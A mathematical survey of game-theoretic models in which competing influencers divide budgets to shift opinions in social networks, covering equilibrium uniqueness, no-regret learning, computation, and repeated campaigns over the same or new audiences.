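The proof by Christia and colleagues can be repaired, because it needs strict convexity for only one influencer. Suppose that between two equilibria, influencer j's spending on individual i changes by d_ij and total spending on i changes by D_i. Then the combined spending of j's rivals on i changes by D_i − d_ij. If this change were zero for every influencer, every d_ij would equal D_i. Adding over all m influencers would give D_i = mD_i, so D_i and every d_ij would be zero. So if the two equilibria differ, at least one influencer faces different combined rival spending on at least one individual.

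That influencer's share of the individual is strictly convex in the combined spending, because the nonzero initial share keeps the numerator positive. The individual's influence weight is also positive, since people always give some weight to their own innate opinion. Ω would then be below 1 halfway between the two equilibria, so there can be only one equilibrium.

### The second route to uniqueness

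Bastopcu and colleagues prove uniqueness with second derivatives and Goodman's condition. Their game has several campaigns, but if the influencers know all the audiences in advance, it is equivalent to one campaign on a larger audience. As before, let y_ij be influencer j's total support at individual i, and S_i everyone's. The second derivative of j's payoff in its own spending on i is

−2ρ_i (S_i − y_ij) / S_i³,

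which is negative as long as a rival has some support there. The second derivative in any two rivals' spending on i, or in one rival's spending twice, is always

2ρ_i y_ij / S_i³.

The rivals' block of the Hessian therefore has the same number in every entry, so it has at most one positive eigenvalue, and its other m − 2 eigenvalues are zero. The payoff is convex in the rivals' spending, but not strictly convex when there are three or more influencers. The zero eigenvalues correspond to changes in which one rival spends more and another spends less by the same amount, as when Blue and Green swap spending levels.

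Goodman's condition avoids the problem because it requires strict concavity only in a player's own strategy. The payoffs have a constant sum, and each is strictly concave in the influencer's own spending, so the game passes Rosen's test and the equilibrium is unique.

A single formula contains both proofs, although neither paper writes it down. For changes d_ij in spending, with total D_i at individual i, the quantity d · (G + Gᵀ)d in Rosen's test is the sum over all individuals of

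−(2ρ_i / S_i³) × [ the sum over j of (S_i − y_ij) d_ij² + the sum over j of y_ij (D_i − d_ij)² ].

The terms with d_ij² come from diminishing returns to an influencer's own spending, and the terms with (D_i − d_ij)² come from convexity in rivals' combined spending. Uniqueness follows if either group of terms is positive whenever the strategies differ.

| | Christia and colleagues, repaired | Bastopcu and colleagues |
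|---|---|---|
| Strictness comes from | Rivals' combined spending | An influencer's own spending |
| Sufficient condition on initial opinions | Every influencer has some support at every individual | No influencer has all the support at any individual |
| How people talk | Friedkin–Johnsen, until opinions settle | DeGroot, for a fixed time |
| Limits on spending per person | None | Allowed |

The conditions on initial opinions are the same with two influencers, but the condition in the right-hand column is weaker with three or more. For example, a new party that nobody supports yet has initial shares of zero, so the 2021 theorem's uniqueness claim doesn't apply to it, but the argument from own spending still does.

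Bastopcu and colleagues leave out this condition and allow an individual to start entirely on one side. Their theorem can then fail if spending per person is limited. Suppose Ann has an influence weight of 0.2 and Ben 1.8, and Ann starts fully in Red's favor while Ben is evenly split. Red has 2 units to spend and Blue has 0.5, and neither may spend more than 1 on either person.

In equilibrium, Red spends 1 unit on Ben, and Blue spends its entire half unit on Ben too, because its return there is 0.432, compared with at most 0.2 on Ann. Red has no use for its other unit. It can spend any part of it on Ann, who is already fully on its side, or keep it, and each choice gives a different equilibrium with the same payoffs. Without the limits, Red would spend that unit on Ben, and the equilibrium would again be unique.

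### Learning the equilibrium by playing

An influencer's regret after T rounds is the amount by which the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have beaten its actual total payoff. With no-regret learning, regret divided by T goes to zero. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav proved that in a socially concave game, the players' average strategies then approach an equilibrium. Madmon and colleagues restate the bound. If player j's payoff has weight α_j in the concave sum, the average strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium with

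ε = (α_1 Reg_1 + … + α_m Reg_m) / (α_min T),

where Reg_j is player j's regret and α_min is the smallest weight. In a constant-sum game all the weights can be equal, so ε is simply the sum of the players' average regrets.

The proof is short for a constant-sum game. Let M_j be what influencer j would earn from its best response to the others' average strategies.

1. If j had played that response in every round, it would have earned, on average, at most its actual average payoff plus its average regret.
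2. Because j's payoff is convex in the others' strategies, that response earns at least as much on average against their varying strategies as it does against their average strategies. Influencer j's actual average payoff plus its average regret is therefore at least M_j.
3. Add this up over all influencers. Their actual average payoffs add up to the constant total, and so do their payoffs when everyone plays their average strategy. The amounts that influencers could gain by leaving the average strategies therefore add up to at most the sum of the average regrets.
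4. None of these possible gains is negative, so each of them alone is at most that sum.

The regret of a common gradient method grows like √T over T rounds, so its average regret shrinks like 1/√T. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on average regret is ten times smaller.

This theorem concerns averages, and the strategies may never settle. Nadav gives an example in which Alice and Bob each send one unit of traffic over two identical roads, where the delay equals the amount of traffic. They use different roads each day and swap the next. Each has a delay of 1, and any fixed division of their traffic would have given them an average delay of at least 1.25, so neither has any regret. They never play the equilibrium, which is their average strategy of sending half on each road.

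This cannot go on under the share rule if every influencer has some support at every individual. Let e be the equilibrium, and add up what each influencer would gain by switching to its part of e while the others keep their current strategies. Summed over all rounds, this total gain is at most the sum of the influencers' regrets. In each round, it is zero when they play e, and it is strictly convex in their current strategies by the same counting argument that repaired the uniqueness proof.

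Nobody benefits from moving away from an equilibrium, so the total gain cannot fall at first as the strategies move away from e. Because the gain is also strictly convex and starts at zero, it must then become positive. The gain is therefore at least some fixed positive amount whenever play is more than a given distance from e, so the fraction of rounds with play that far away must shrink to zero. The traffic example lacks strict convexity because delay is linear in the other driver's traffic.

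Some learning methods have stronger guarantees. *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (2018) proves that under a Rosen-type condition, a wide class of no-regret methods converges to equilibrium with probability one, even if players observe only their own payoffs. In *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021), the players' strategies also converge, and each player's total regret stays bounded however long they play.

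These guarantees assume that everyone uses a suitable method. In *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026) study bidders who receive shares in proportion to their bids and value them logarithmically. Gradient methods reach the equilibrium in their model even if bidders adjust at different speeds. But in simulations where some bidders used one method and the rest another, play sometimes failed to converge, although average payoffs stayed close to their equilibrium values.

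Repeated best responses are less reliable than no-regret learning when bidders value their shares linearly. Nadav considers n identical bidders who each value the whole resource at 1 and pay what they bid. If they all start with the same bid and respond simultaneously, a small deviation from the equilibrium bid is multiplied by about 1 − n/2 in each round. Nadav states in the thesis that the process can diverge with four or more bidders, but the proof uses an incorrect bound. Small deviations grow with five or more bidders, but with exactly four, the multiplier is −1 and the deviations shrink very slowly. Starting from 0.250, the four bidders' bids go to 0.116, 0.242, 0.126 and 0.237 as they approach the equilibrium of 0.1875.

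### Computing the equilibrium

The minimization problem in the uniqueness proof also gives a way to compute the equilibrium. Christia and colleagues write it as a convex program with a number ω_j for each influencer:

minimize ω_1 + … + ω_m, where each ω_j is at least what influencer j would earn from any allowed alternative, given the others' strategies.

There are infinitely many alternatives, so a computer cannot list all the constraints. It can still check them, because finding the most profitable alternative for one influencer is a concave maximization problem. If that alternative earns more than ω_j, its constraint is violated. Otherwise, all of that influencer's constraints hold. Methods such as the ellipsoid algorithm need only this check to solve a convex program in polynomial time. The exact amounts may be irrational, so the solution is approximate, accurate to as many digits as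 the user requests.

For two influencers, Christia and colleagues use a simpler method called mirror descent. Each influencer starts by dividing its budget, for example equally. In each step, it multiplies the fraction of the budget it spends on each individual by e^(ηg), where g is the rate at which its payoff rises with that fraction and η is a small step size. It then rescales the fractions to add up to 1. Spending therefore moves toward individuals with high returns and never becomes negative.

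In the contest over Ida, Jon and Kay, Red has 3 units and Blue has 1.5. If each starts by splitting its budget equally among the three, one more unit of Red's money would return 0.264 on Ida, 0.160 on Jon and 0.072 on Kay. With η = 0.5, one step changes Red's spending from 1 unit each to 1.15 on Ida, 0.99 on Jon and 0.86 on Kay. In equilibrium, Red spends 1.85, 1 and 0.15 on them, respectively.

The tests used two types of random network. In Barabási–Albert networks, each new person is more likely to form ties with people who already have many, which creates a few hubs. Watts–Strogatz networks start as a ring of neighbors, then some ties are redirected at random. The plotted examples are Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 and 10,000 people and a Watts–Strogatz network of 1,000. Blue's budget was 10% of the number of people and Red's was 50%. Most people started evenly split between the two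 sides, but a randomly chosen 10% started at 0.9 for one side or the other.

The researchers ran 10,000 steps of size 0.0003 on a laptop and reported that the strategies converged quickly. Spending reflected people's initial opinions and, "to some extent", the structure of the network.

The formula for equilibrium spending helps explain this pattern. If the 10% are divided equally between the sides, Blue's total support is 0.6 per person, so the formula gives 0.6ρ_i − x_i as Blue's spending on individual i. For this to be positive, the person's influence weight must be above 0.83 if they start evenly split, 1.5 if they support Blue, and 0.17 if they support Red. Blue should therefore spend heavily on Red's supporters and often nothing on its own. In the cases where Blue should spend nothing, the formula gives negative amounts and has to be replaced by an algorithm.

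The tests show that the method is practical for two influencers on large networks, but they do not include three or more, for whom the saddle-point version of mirror descent is unavailable. For that case, Bastopcu and colleagues propose gradient ascent with a penalty on each influencer's spending. The penalty rate rises when the influencer exceeds its budget and falls when it spends less.

### When spending changes whom people listen to

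In all these games, influencers spend once and then leave people to talk. In *Multiagent Social Influence*, Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025) propose a Social Influence Game in which influencers keep talking too. Each influencer has a fixed opinion and buys attention from individuals. At every step, individual i takes a weighted average of the opinions of friends and influencers. The friends' weights add up to 1, and each influencer's weight is the amount b_ij they spend on i. If influencers spend 1 unit in total on an individual, that person gives half of their attention to influencers and half to friends.

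Initial opinions have no lasting effect in this game, provided that influence from at least one influencer reaches everyone. Influence weights are also not fixed. If Blue buys more of Ben's attention, Ben passes on less of what he hears from Ann, so Red gains less from persuading her. The formula for equilibrium spending no longer applies.

Tumu and colleagues describe finding a best response as a non-convex problem, and prove that it is a difference-of-convex program, meaning that its objective and constraints are differences of convex functions. This is a weak property, because every function with continuous second derivatives is a difference of convex functions on a bounded region. The original problem is actually concave in the influencer's own spending, as the following argument shows.

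Cal's final share for Blue is the probability that a random walk starting from Cal ends at Blue. At each step, the walk moves from an individual to a friend or an influencer with probability equal to the attention the individual gives them, and it stops when it reaches an influencer. Let s_i be everyone's total spending on individual i. The probability of each route to Blue is a fixed number, times Blue's spending on the last individual, times a factor of 1/(1 + s_i) for every visit to an individual i. The logarithm of the product of these factors is a sum of terms −log(1 + s_i), which is convex, so the product is convex too. Blue's final shares are sums of these route probabilities, so they are convex in its rivals' spending.

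With two influencers, Red's total share is n minus Blue's, so it is concave in Red's own spending. With more influencers, Tumu and colleagues represent opinions as vectors of length 1, and each influencer wants the average opinion to point in its own direction. Red's payoff is then n minus a weighted sum of its rivals' total shares. Each rival's weight is 1 minus the dot product of its opinion vector and Red's, so the weight is never negative, and Red's payoff is still concave in its own spending.

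Suppose that Red and Blue each have 1 unit to spend on Ann, Ben and Cal, and that Blue spends a third on each. Red's total share, out of 3, is

| Red's spending | Red's total share |
|---|---|
| All on Ben | 1.375 |
| All on Ann | 1.026 |
| Half on each | 1.426 |

The even split beats the average of the other two plans (1.200), as concavity implies. It also beats spending everything on Ben, although he is the most central person.

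The game is constant-sum when there are two influencers or when the influencers' opinions are equally far apart, as in the experiments. In both cases it is socially concave, so averages of no-regret play approach an equilibrium. If every individual can influence every other through some chain, and all influencers spend their whole budgets, which is always in their interest, then payoffs are continuous and a pure equilibrium exists. Some routes pass through every individual, which makes the convexity strict, so Goodman's condition applies and the equilibrium is unique.

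Tumu and colleagues tested how well one influencer can respond to rivals who spend at random, on networks of 10 to 1,000 people, but did not compute equilibria. Their method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation, improved on random spending by 0.425 on average, compared with 0.454 for a general nonlinear solver. These averages are not fully comparable, because the nonlinear solver produced no results above 100 people and improvements tend to be smaller in larger networks. Their method was more than ten times as fast and was the only one that finished within 2,000 seconds on networks of 900 or more.

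The linear approximation also leaves out part of the return on spending. Let c_i be the total effect that a small push to individual i's opinion has on everyone's final opinions. When influencers' opinions are equally far apart, Red's return from spending one more unit on i is proportional to c_i times the part of i's opinion that Red has not yet won. The approximation ranks individuals by c_i alone, so Red can end up spending more on people who already agree with it. Because the problem is concave, an ordinary gradient method that uses the full return would find the exact best response.

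## Repeated campaigns on the same audience, 2018 to 2022

When a party campaigns to the same voters in spring and again in autumn, the autumn campaign starts from the opinions left by the spring campaign and the summer's conversations. Spending in spring can therefore give the party an early advantage, but autumn spending by either party weakens the influence of the spring spending. How a party should divide its budget over time depends on which of these effects is larger and on when opinions count.

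### Spending early or late

Suppose one voter starts evenly split between Red and Blue. Each party has 1 unit for two campaigns and must spend it all in one. The share rule applies in both campaigns, and the voter's share after the first is the initial share in the second.

If Red spends early and Blue late, Red's share first rises to (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Blue's money then cuts it to 0.75/2 = 0.375.

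| | Red's share after the first campaign | Red's share after the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red early, Blue late | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| Red late, Blue early | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Both late | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If only the final opinion counts, as in an election, the late spender wins by 0.625 to 0.375, and spending late is better whatever the rival does. If opinions after each campaign count equally, as they might for a firm that sells all year, the early spender wins by 1.125 to 0.875, and spending early is always better.

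The reason is clearest in a formula. Let p_1 and p_2 be what Red spends in the two campaigns, and s_1 and s_2 what both parties spend together. Red's final share is

(0.5 + p_1) / ((1 + s_1)(1 + s_2)) + p_2 / (1 + s_2).

The second campaign divides the weight of the voter's original opinion and of the first campaign by 1 + s_2. A unit from the second campaign is also divided by 1 + s_2, but not by 1 + s_1, so it counts 1 + s_1 times as much in the final share as a unit from the first.

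Parties that can split their budgets still spend everything late if only the final opinion counts. If the opinions after both campaigns count, spending everything early is no longer an equilibrium. If Blue did so, Red would earn 1.018 instead of 1 by keeping about a quarter of its budget for the second campaign, when Blue has nothing left. In equilibrium, each party spends 0.75 early and 0.25 late.

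Some early spending can be worthwhile even when only the final opinion counts, because its effect has time to spread through the network. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal start evenly split, each party has 1 unit to spend, and the voters talk for a long time after each campaign. Ben's influence weight is 9/7. In equilibrium, each party spends 1/7 of a unit on Ben in the first campaign and the other 6/7 on all three voters in the second. Neither party spends anything early on Ann or Cal, whose weights are below 1.

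### Two phases with a fading first impression

*Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network* (Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues, 2018) studies the same choice without the share rule. Two camps pull opinions toward +1 and −1. In each of two phases, opinions follow Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics until they settle, and the settled opinions from the first phase become people's innate opinions in the second. Each camp divides its budget between the phases, and only the sum of opinions at the end of the second phase counts.

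In this model, a unit spent on person i always pushes i's opinion by the same amount, however much anyone else spends, so later spending doesn't dilute the effect of early spending. That effect fades because people give only part of their attention to their innate opinions.

Two numbers for each person i determine what a camp should do. The first, r_i, is the effect that a push of size 1 to person i has on everyone's opinions within a single phase. The second, s_i, is the effect of the same push made one phase earlier. It equals the change the push causes in each person's first-phase opinion, multiplied by the weight that person gives to their innate opinion and by that person's r, summed over everyone. Dhamal and colleagues call s_i a two-phase version of Katz centrality, a standard measure of influence that counts chains of contacts of every length.

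For example, suppose a leader who listens to nobody has 20 followers, each of whom gives the leader's opinion a weight of 0.2. Everyone gives their own innate opinion a weight of 0.6. A push of 1 to the leader in the second phase adds 1 to the leader's opinion and 0.2 to each follower's, so r is 5. If the push comes in the first phase, 0.6 of each change carries over to the second. The leader's remaining 0.6 adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the total, and the followers' remaining changes add 20 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.4, so s is 5.4 and spending early is better. If people give their innate opinions a weight of 0.5 instead, s falls to 4.5 and spending late is better.

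Since returns on spending never diminish, each camp puts its whole budget on one person in one phase. It chooses the person and phase with the largest effect, after allowing for how strongly that person responds to the camp. Its best choice does not depend on its rival's. A myopic camp, which considers only the first phase, spends everything in that phase on the person with the largest immediate effect. In the example with a weight of 0.5, this reduces its influence by a tenth.

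### When opinions affect how people respond

The same researchers then made a camp more persuasive with people who already lean its way, in *A Two Phase Investment Game for Competitive Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2018). A person who gives weight w to an innate opinion z responds to the +1 camp with strength θ(1 + wz)/2 and to the −1 camp with strength θ(1 − wz)/2, where θ is the person's total responsiveness to campaigning. In this model, first-phase spending also makes second-phase spending more effective, so a camp may want to spend in both phases.

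Consider a single donor with no friends, a neutral starting opinion, and w = θ = 0.5, and let one camp have 10 units. If it spends a in the first phase and b in the second, the donor's final opinion is

0.125a + 0.25b + 0.03125ab.

The best split is 3 units early and 7 late, for a final opinion of 2.78, compared with 2.5 if all the money comes late and 1.25 if it all comes early. (The model lets opinions go beyond 1. Dhamal and colleagues interpret them as amounts that people would donate to one cause or the other.)

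With two camps, each camp's best choice depends on the other's. Each camp still needs to spend on only one person per phase, because its payoff is linear in its spending within each phase. For every combination of people the camps might choose, Dhamal and colleagues find a way for each camp to split its budget between the two phases so that neither would gain by changing its split alone. With n people, each camp has n² + 1 options, including spending nothing. They put the payoffs for these options in a table and use a linear program to find a mixed equilibrium.

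The table gives Red a different budget split for each pair of people that Blue might choose, but if Blue randomizes, Red has to choose a split without knowing which pair Blue has drawn. The linear program therefore solves a different game, in which the camps see each other's choice of people before they divide their money. The original game does have a mixed equilibrium, because its payoffs are continuous and its strategy sets are closed and bounded, but the program doesn't necessarily find it.

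The simulations used a single camp and a network of 15,233 physicists linked by joint papers. When people gave little weight to their innate opinions, the camp did best by spending almost its entire budget in the second phase. The best first-phase share grew with that weight. With a budget of 100 and a weight of 0.5, the best pair of people to invest in produced a total opinion of 666, while most pairs produced less than 100. Spending half the budget in each phase on the person with the most ties came close to the optimum when the weight was moderate or high.

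For two camps, the computation was practical only on a small network, a karate club with 34 members and 78 ties. Each camp had 5 units to spend, and everyone started slightly in favor of one side. When members gave a high weight to their innate opinions, both camps spent everything in the first phase on the same person. At lower weights, they randomized and spent less in the first phase on average. When the weight was low, a camp lost heavily if it ignored the second phase. Planning for both phases but ignoring the rival lost a camp almost nothing, although Dhamal and colleagues suspect that this result is specific to such a small network.

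### Firms that stop advertising

Two firms may play the one-campaign equilibrium each time instead of planning across campaigns. Varma, Lasaulce and colleagues (2020) study the outcome of this behavior in *Allocating marketing resources over social networks*. They keep the payoffs of the one-campaign model, with λ_R and λ_B as the costs per unit of advertising, but give each firm a new budget for every campaign. Each firm earns 1 per unit of opinion.

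If budgets are large enough not to matter, each firm advertises to a consumer until the return on one more unit equals its cost. For a consumer i to whom both firms advertise, the two conditions give total support of ρ_i/(λ_R + λ_B), and Red's share of it is

η = λ_B / (λ_R + λ_B).

The consumer's earlier opinion doesn't appear in this expression, so each campaign resets every such consumer to the same share. Consumers with little influence may see no advertising, but they listen to the others. Varma and colleagues prove that if every consumer can influence every other through some chain, and at least one consumer's weight exceeds λ_R + λ_B in every campaign, all opinions converge to η. If the largest weight is below that threshold, the firms may choose to stop advertising, and the consumers can settle on any of a range of opinions.

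Once everyone has reached η, each firm's advertising only cancels the other's, so both would gain if both stopped. Varma and colleagues propose a plan they call coopetition, in which the firms play the one-campaign equilibrium for some number of campaigns and then stop advertising. They prove that both firms earn more this way than by repeating the equilibrium in every campaign, if opinions are close enough to η when the advertising ends.

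In the simulation with 50 consumers, Red's advertising costs 1 per unit and Blue's costs 0.5, so η is 1/3. By the fifth campaign, all opinions are within 0.01 of that value. From then on, Red earns about 17 per campaign and Blue about 34 if both firms have stopped advertising, compared with about 13 and 30 if both continue. Stopping saves both firms the same amount because, at η, Red buys half as much advertising as Blue but pays twice as much per unit. The two firms spend equal amounts at η whatever their unit costs.

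The plan is not an equilibrium, and Varma and colleagues don't present it as one. Take a consumer with an influence weight of 3 whose opinion is already at η. If both firms advertise, Red earns 0.67 from this consumer and Blue earns 1.67. If both stop, Red earns 1 and Blue earns 2. But if Blue stops and Red secretly buys 0.41 units of advertising, Red earns 1.17 and Blue's revenue falls to 1.41. A firm gains by advertising after agreeing to stop whenever the consumer's weight exceeds λ_R + λ_B, which is also the condition for both firms to advertise at η. A threat to resume advertising might deter this in earlier campaigns, but not in the last one, when a firm has no future sales to lose.

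Repeating the one-campaign equilibrium is not generally an equilibrium of the longer contest either. It does not account for how advertising in one campaign affects opinions in later ones, so a firm that looked ahead would usually spend more in the early campaigns. The simulation therefore compares two policies but does not show what firms would do if each planned all its campaigns in its own interest.

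### Planning every campaign in advance

Etesami answers that question for open-loop strategies, in which an influencer fixes its spending for all campaigns at the start. Any number of influencers can compete, and each divides one total budget among the campaigns and the individuals.

Opinions alternate between two kinds of change. During each gap between campaigns, people average their opinions in continuous time. At each campaign, opinions jump according to the share rule. Let A_k be the averaging matrix for the gap after campaign k, which is e^(−LT) with T equal to the length of the gap. Let D_k be a diagonal matrix whose entry for individual i is 1 divided by (1 + everyone's spending on i in campaign k). If x_j lists the individuals' shares for influencer j just before the first campaign, and b_j(k) lists what j spends in campaign k, their shares at the end of two campaigns are

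A_2 D_2 A_1 D_1 x_j + A_2 D_2 A_1 D_1 b_j(1) + A_2 D_2 b_j(2).

The three terms are the remaining effects of the original opinions, the first campaign's spending and the second campaign's spending. Each further campaign multiplies all the earlier terms by another pair of matrices and adds its own term.

Multiplying out the matrices gives a sum over the routes by which support can travel. For instance, some of Ann's original support for Red may reach Ben during the first gap and Cal during the second. This route contributes Ann's initial share, times the weight that Ben gives Ann in the first gap, times the weight that Cal gives Ben in the second, divided by

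(1 + spending on Ann in campaign 1) × (1 + spending on Ben in campaign 2).

Every route has this form, with one such factor for each campaign the support passes through.

Etesami's main lemma is that influencer j's shares are convex in its rivals' spending across all campaigns jointly. When j's own spending is fixed, the numerator for each route is a nonnegative constant. Dividing it by a product of such factors gives a convex function, for the same reason as in the Social Influence Game, so the sum over all routes is also convex.

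The theorem follows the same pattern as the one-campaign results. If each influencer's payoff is increasing and convex in its own opinion shares, and some weighted sum of the payoffs is concave in all the spending, the game is socially concave and therefore has a pure open-loop equilibrium. If influencers simulate the whole sequence of campaigns many times and adjust their plans by no-regret learning, their average plans approach equilibrium.

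The theorem leaves open whether the equilibrium is unique, but Goodman's condition can establish this in the usual case, where payoffs are total opinion and have a constant sum. Suppose no individual is entirely on one influencer's side before the first campaign. Then some of each individual's original support for j's rivals remains after every campaign, and its contribution to the rivals' payoff is strictly convex in j's spending on that individual. The rivals' combined payoff is therefore strictly convex in j's whole plan, so j's own payoff is strictly concave. The lemma and the constant sum satisfy Goodman's other two requirements, so the open-loop equilibrium is unique.

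Etesami also solves the single-influencer problem under a simpler rule, in which spending adds directly to a person's opinion up to a maximum of 1. Opinions are then linear in spending, so if payoffs are concave, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time.

### The equilibrium schedule

The open-loop equilibrium has a simple formula when total opinion counts equally at the end of every gap, provided that every influencer spends its whole budget and spends something on every individual in every campaign. Let S_i(k) be the total support of all influencers at individual i in campaign k, and let v_i(k) be the amount that one unit of i's opinion just after campaign k adds to all the opinion totals still to be counted.

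Suppose the first campaign gives influencer j the same share s_j of each person. Talk between people then leaves the shares unchanged, and later spending can do the same. One more unit spent on person i in campaign k returns v_i(k)(1 − s_j)/S_i(k). This return must be the same for every person and campaign, so v_i(k)/S_i(k) equals some constant θ.

In the last campaign, K, v_i(K) is just the influence weight ρ_i(K) for the final gap. In an earlier campaign, a unit of i's opinion spreads to a total of ρ_i(k) by the end of the gap. It counts once there and then enters the next campaign, where each unit is worth θ after dilution. Therefore v_i(k) = (1 + θ)ρ_i(k). Writing c for 1/θ, total support is

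S_i(k) = (1 + c) ρ_i(k) before the last campaign, and S_i(K) = c ρ_i(K) in the last.

Adding up the budgets gives c = (n + B_1 + … + B_m)/(Kn). Influencer j's share, s_j, is its initial support plus its budget, divided by n plus all the budgets, as in a single campaign. In the first campaign, j spends s_j S_i(1) minus its initial share of i on i. In each later campaign, it spends s_j(S_i(k) − 1).

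Since the influence weights add up to n, the number of individuals, total spending is cn in each campaign before the last and (c − 1)n in the last. The last campaign receives less because its spending cannot affect a later one. If the budgets add up to less than (K − 1)n, the formula gives a negative amount for the last campaign and no longer applies.

Etesami's numerical example has three people in a line, with influence running both ways along each tie and every influence weight equal to 1. Everyone starts evenly split between Red and Blue. There are two campaigns, and the budgets are 3 for Red and 5 for Blue. Over 100 rounds of gradient learning, the influencers' average plans level off at equal spending on all three people in each campaign.

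As stated, the example also charges each influencer 1 unit of payoff per unit spent, which implies a different equilibrium. The first money spent on any person in the first campaign raises that person's counted opinion by 0.5 per unit after each of the two campaigns. This total return of 1 only just covers the cost, and further spending returns less. Spending in the second campaign returns even less. If influencers may keep their money, as the stated constraint allows, neither spends anything.

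Etesami's statement that the payoffs have a constant sum assumes instead that both influencers spend everything. The costs are then fixed and drop out of the decision, and the formula gives

| Spending per person | First campaign | Second campaign | Share of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (budget 3) | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Blue (budget 5) | 1.17 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Both influencers spend more than half of their budgets in the first campaign.

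### What changes if influencers can watch opinions

Real campaigns commission polls and can change their plans. A feedback strategy is a rule that sets spending in each campaign based on the opinions and budgets observed at that point. *Dynamic noncooperative game theory* (Başar and Olsder, 1982), the standard textbook on games played over time, defines a game partly by what players can observe, because changing what they observe can change the equilibria even if the payoffs stay the same.

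If nothing in the game is random, an open-loop equilibrium remains an equilibrium when influencers can observe opinions. When Blue follows a fixed plan, Red can calculate in advance how opinions will respond to anything it does, so it learns nothing new from polls. Any rule Red might use to adjust its spending to opinions would produce a definite sequence of spending against Blue's plan, and Red could have chosen that sequence at the start. So if no fixed plan improves on Red's equilibrium plan, no such rule does either.

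Following the plan may still be a bad choice after one party departs from it. In the example with one voter where both opinions count, each party should spend 0.75 units in the first campaign and 0.25 in the second. Suppose Blue spends nothing in the first campaign by mistake, and its share falls to 0.29. If it then followed its plan and spent 0.25 in the second, its share would rise to 0.36 and 0.75 units would go unused. Spending everything it had left would raise its share to 0.57. With several voters, Red's plan can also be a bad choice, because it fixes amounts for voters whose opinions are no longer what Red expected.

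An equilibrium is called subgame perfect, or strongly time-consistent, if its strategies are still an equilibrium from every possible situation, including those that arise only by mistake. Open-loop equilibria generally meet only the weaker standard that no player wants to abandon the plan if everyone has followed it so far.

Observation can also create new equilibria, because players can threaten to react to what they observe. Başar (2026), in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, returns to a 1974 example in which two players want to keep a shared quantity near zero without much effort. The first player acts in both stages and the second only in the first stage. The sensible final move is to cancel half of the remaining quantity. But the first player can add a reaction term that is zero if the quantity is where the equilibrium predicts and grows as the quantity departs from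 there. This term changes the second player's incentives.

The reaction can have any strength in a continuous range, and each strength gives a different equilibrium. Stronger reactions lower the first player's costs and raise the second player's. Only the equilibrium with no reaction term is subgame perfect. Başar explains that small random disturbances remove all the others if the disturbances can push the quantity to any value. Players then sometimes face the situations their threats describe and have to respond in the way that is actually best for them.

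This multiplicity matters less for two influencers in a constant-sum contest. The open-loop equilibrium is still an equilibrium when they can observe opinions through polls, and all equilibria of a two-player constant-sum game give the same payoffs. Polls therefore cannot raise either influencer's equilibrium payoff, though they can help an influencer exploit a rival's mistakes. With three or more influencers, or with advertising that the firms could agree to reduce, payoffs can differ across equilibria. Etesami does not compute equilibria in which influencers respond to current opinions, leaving this to future work.

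## Repeated campaigns on new audiences, 2023 to 2025

Bastopcu and colleagues study contests in which competitors campaign to a new audience each time, as a party does when it tours the country. Money spent in one town has no effect on opinions in the next, but it leaves less for the rest of the tour. The researchers suggest applying this work to political campaigns that reach one part of society at a time and to personal advertisements on commercial websites.

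The contest has K campaigns, each with a new audience of n individuals. The audience's initial opinions and the length of time T_k its members talk after the spending are drawn from the same distribution in every campaign, independently of the other campaigns. The influencers see these values before they spend. Opinions then follow the share rule and DeGroot averaging, and each influencer's payoff is its total opinion in that audience at the end of the campaign. Influencer j has one budget B_j for the whole contest and can spend at most b̄ on any one person.

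Only the budget links one campaign to the next, and no support carries over. In the game that Etesami studied, opinions last, so later spending dilutes the support that earlier campaigns left behind. The new-audience model avoids this difficulty by leaving out lasting opinions, so it cannot describe a party that returns to the same voters.

### When influencers know the audiences in advance

In the offline version, the influencers know every audience and every T_k before the first campaign. The payoff from each individual depends only on the spending on that individual, and each influencer has a single budget for all campaigns. K campaigns on n individuals are therefore the same contest as one campaign on nK individuals, with individual i in campaign k having influence weight ρ_ik.

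The uniqueness result for one campaign also holds for this larger audience, with the same possible exception when spending per person is capped and some people start entirely on one side.

If no amount comes out negative or above the limit, the formula for equilibrium spending also applies:

b_ij(k) = ρ_ik (X_j + B_j)/(nK) − x_ij(k),

where X_j is the sum of j's initial shares over all nK individuals. The weights in each audience add up to n, so influencer j spends (X_j + B_j)/K in campaign k, minus its initial support there. It brings its total support to the same level in every campaign and therefore spends more on audiences that favor it less. The talking time affects how it divides money within an audience, but not how much the audience gets.

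Suppose each audience is a single voter, there are two campaigns, and the budgets are 2 for Red and 1 for Blue.

| | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| Red's initial share | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Red's spending | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Blue's spending | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Red's final share | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Bastopcu and colleagues call their equilibria closed-loop, a term for strategies that respond to what players observe during the game. However, their uniqueness proof compares plans that the influencers fix in advance. Like Etesami's open-loop plans, these equilibrium plans remain an equilibrium if influencers can watch one another, but the proof does not rule out other equilibria in which influencers react to a rival's earlier spending.

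### A price for money

In the online version, influencers see each audience only when its campaign begins. Suppose first that Red is the only influencer. It must decide how much to spend now without knowing whether better opportunities will come later.

Let θ be the price of budget, meaning what one more unit of money would earn in other campaigns. If Red spends b on a person with influence weight ρ and initial share x, its payoff from that person is ρ(x + b)/(1 + b). This rises with b at the rate ρ(1 − x)/(1 + b)². Red should keep spending until the rate falls to θ, which gives

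b = √(ρ(1 − x)/θ) − 1.

If this is negative, Red spends nothing on the person, and if it is above b̄, Red spends b̄. In the offline version, the right price θ is the one at which Red's total spending over all the campaigns equals its budget. Spending falls as θ rises, so a computer can find this price by trial and error.

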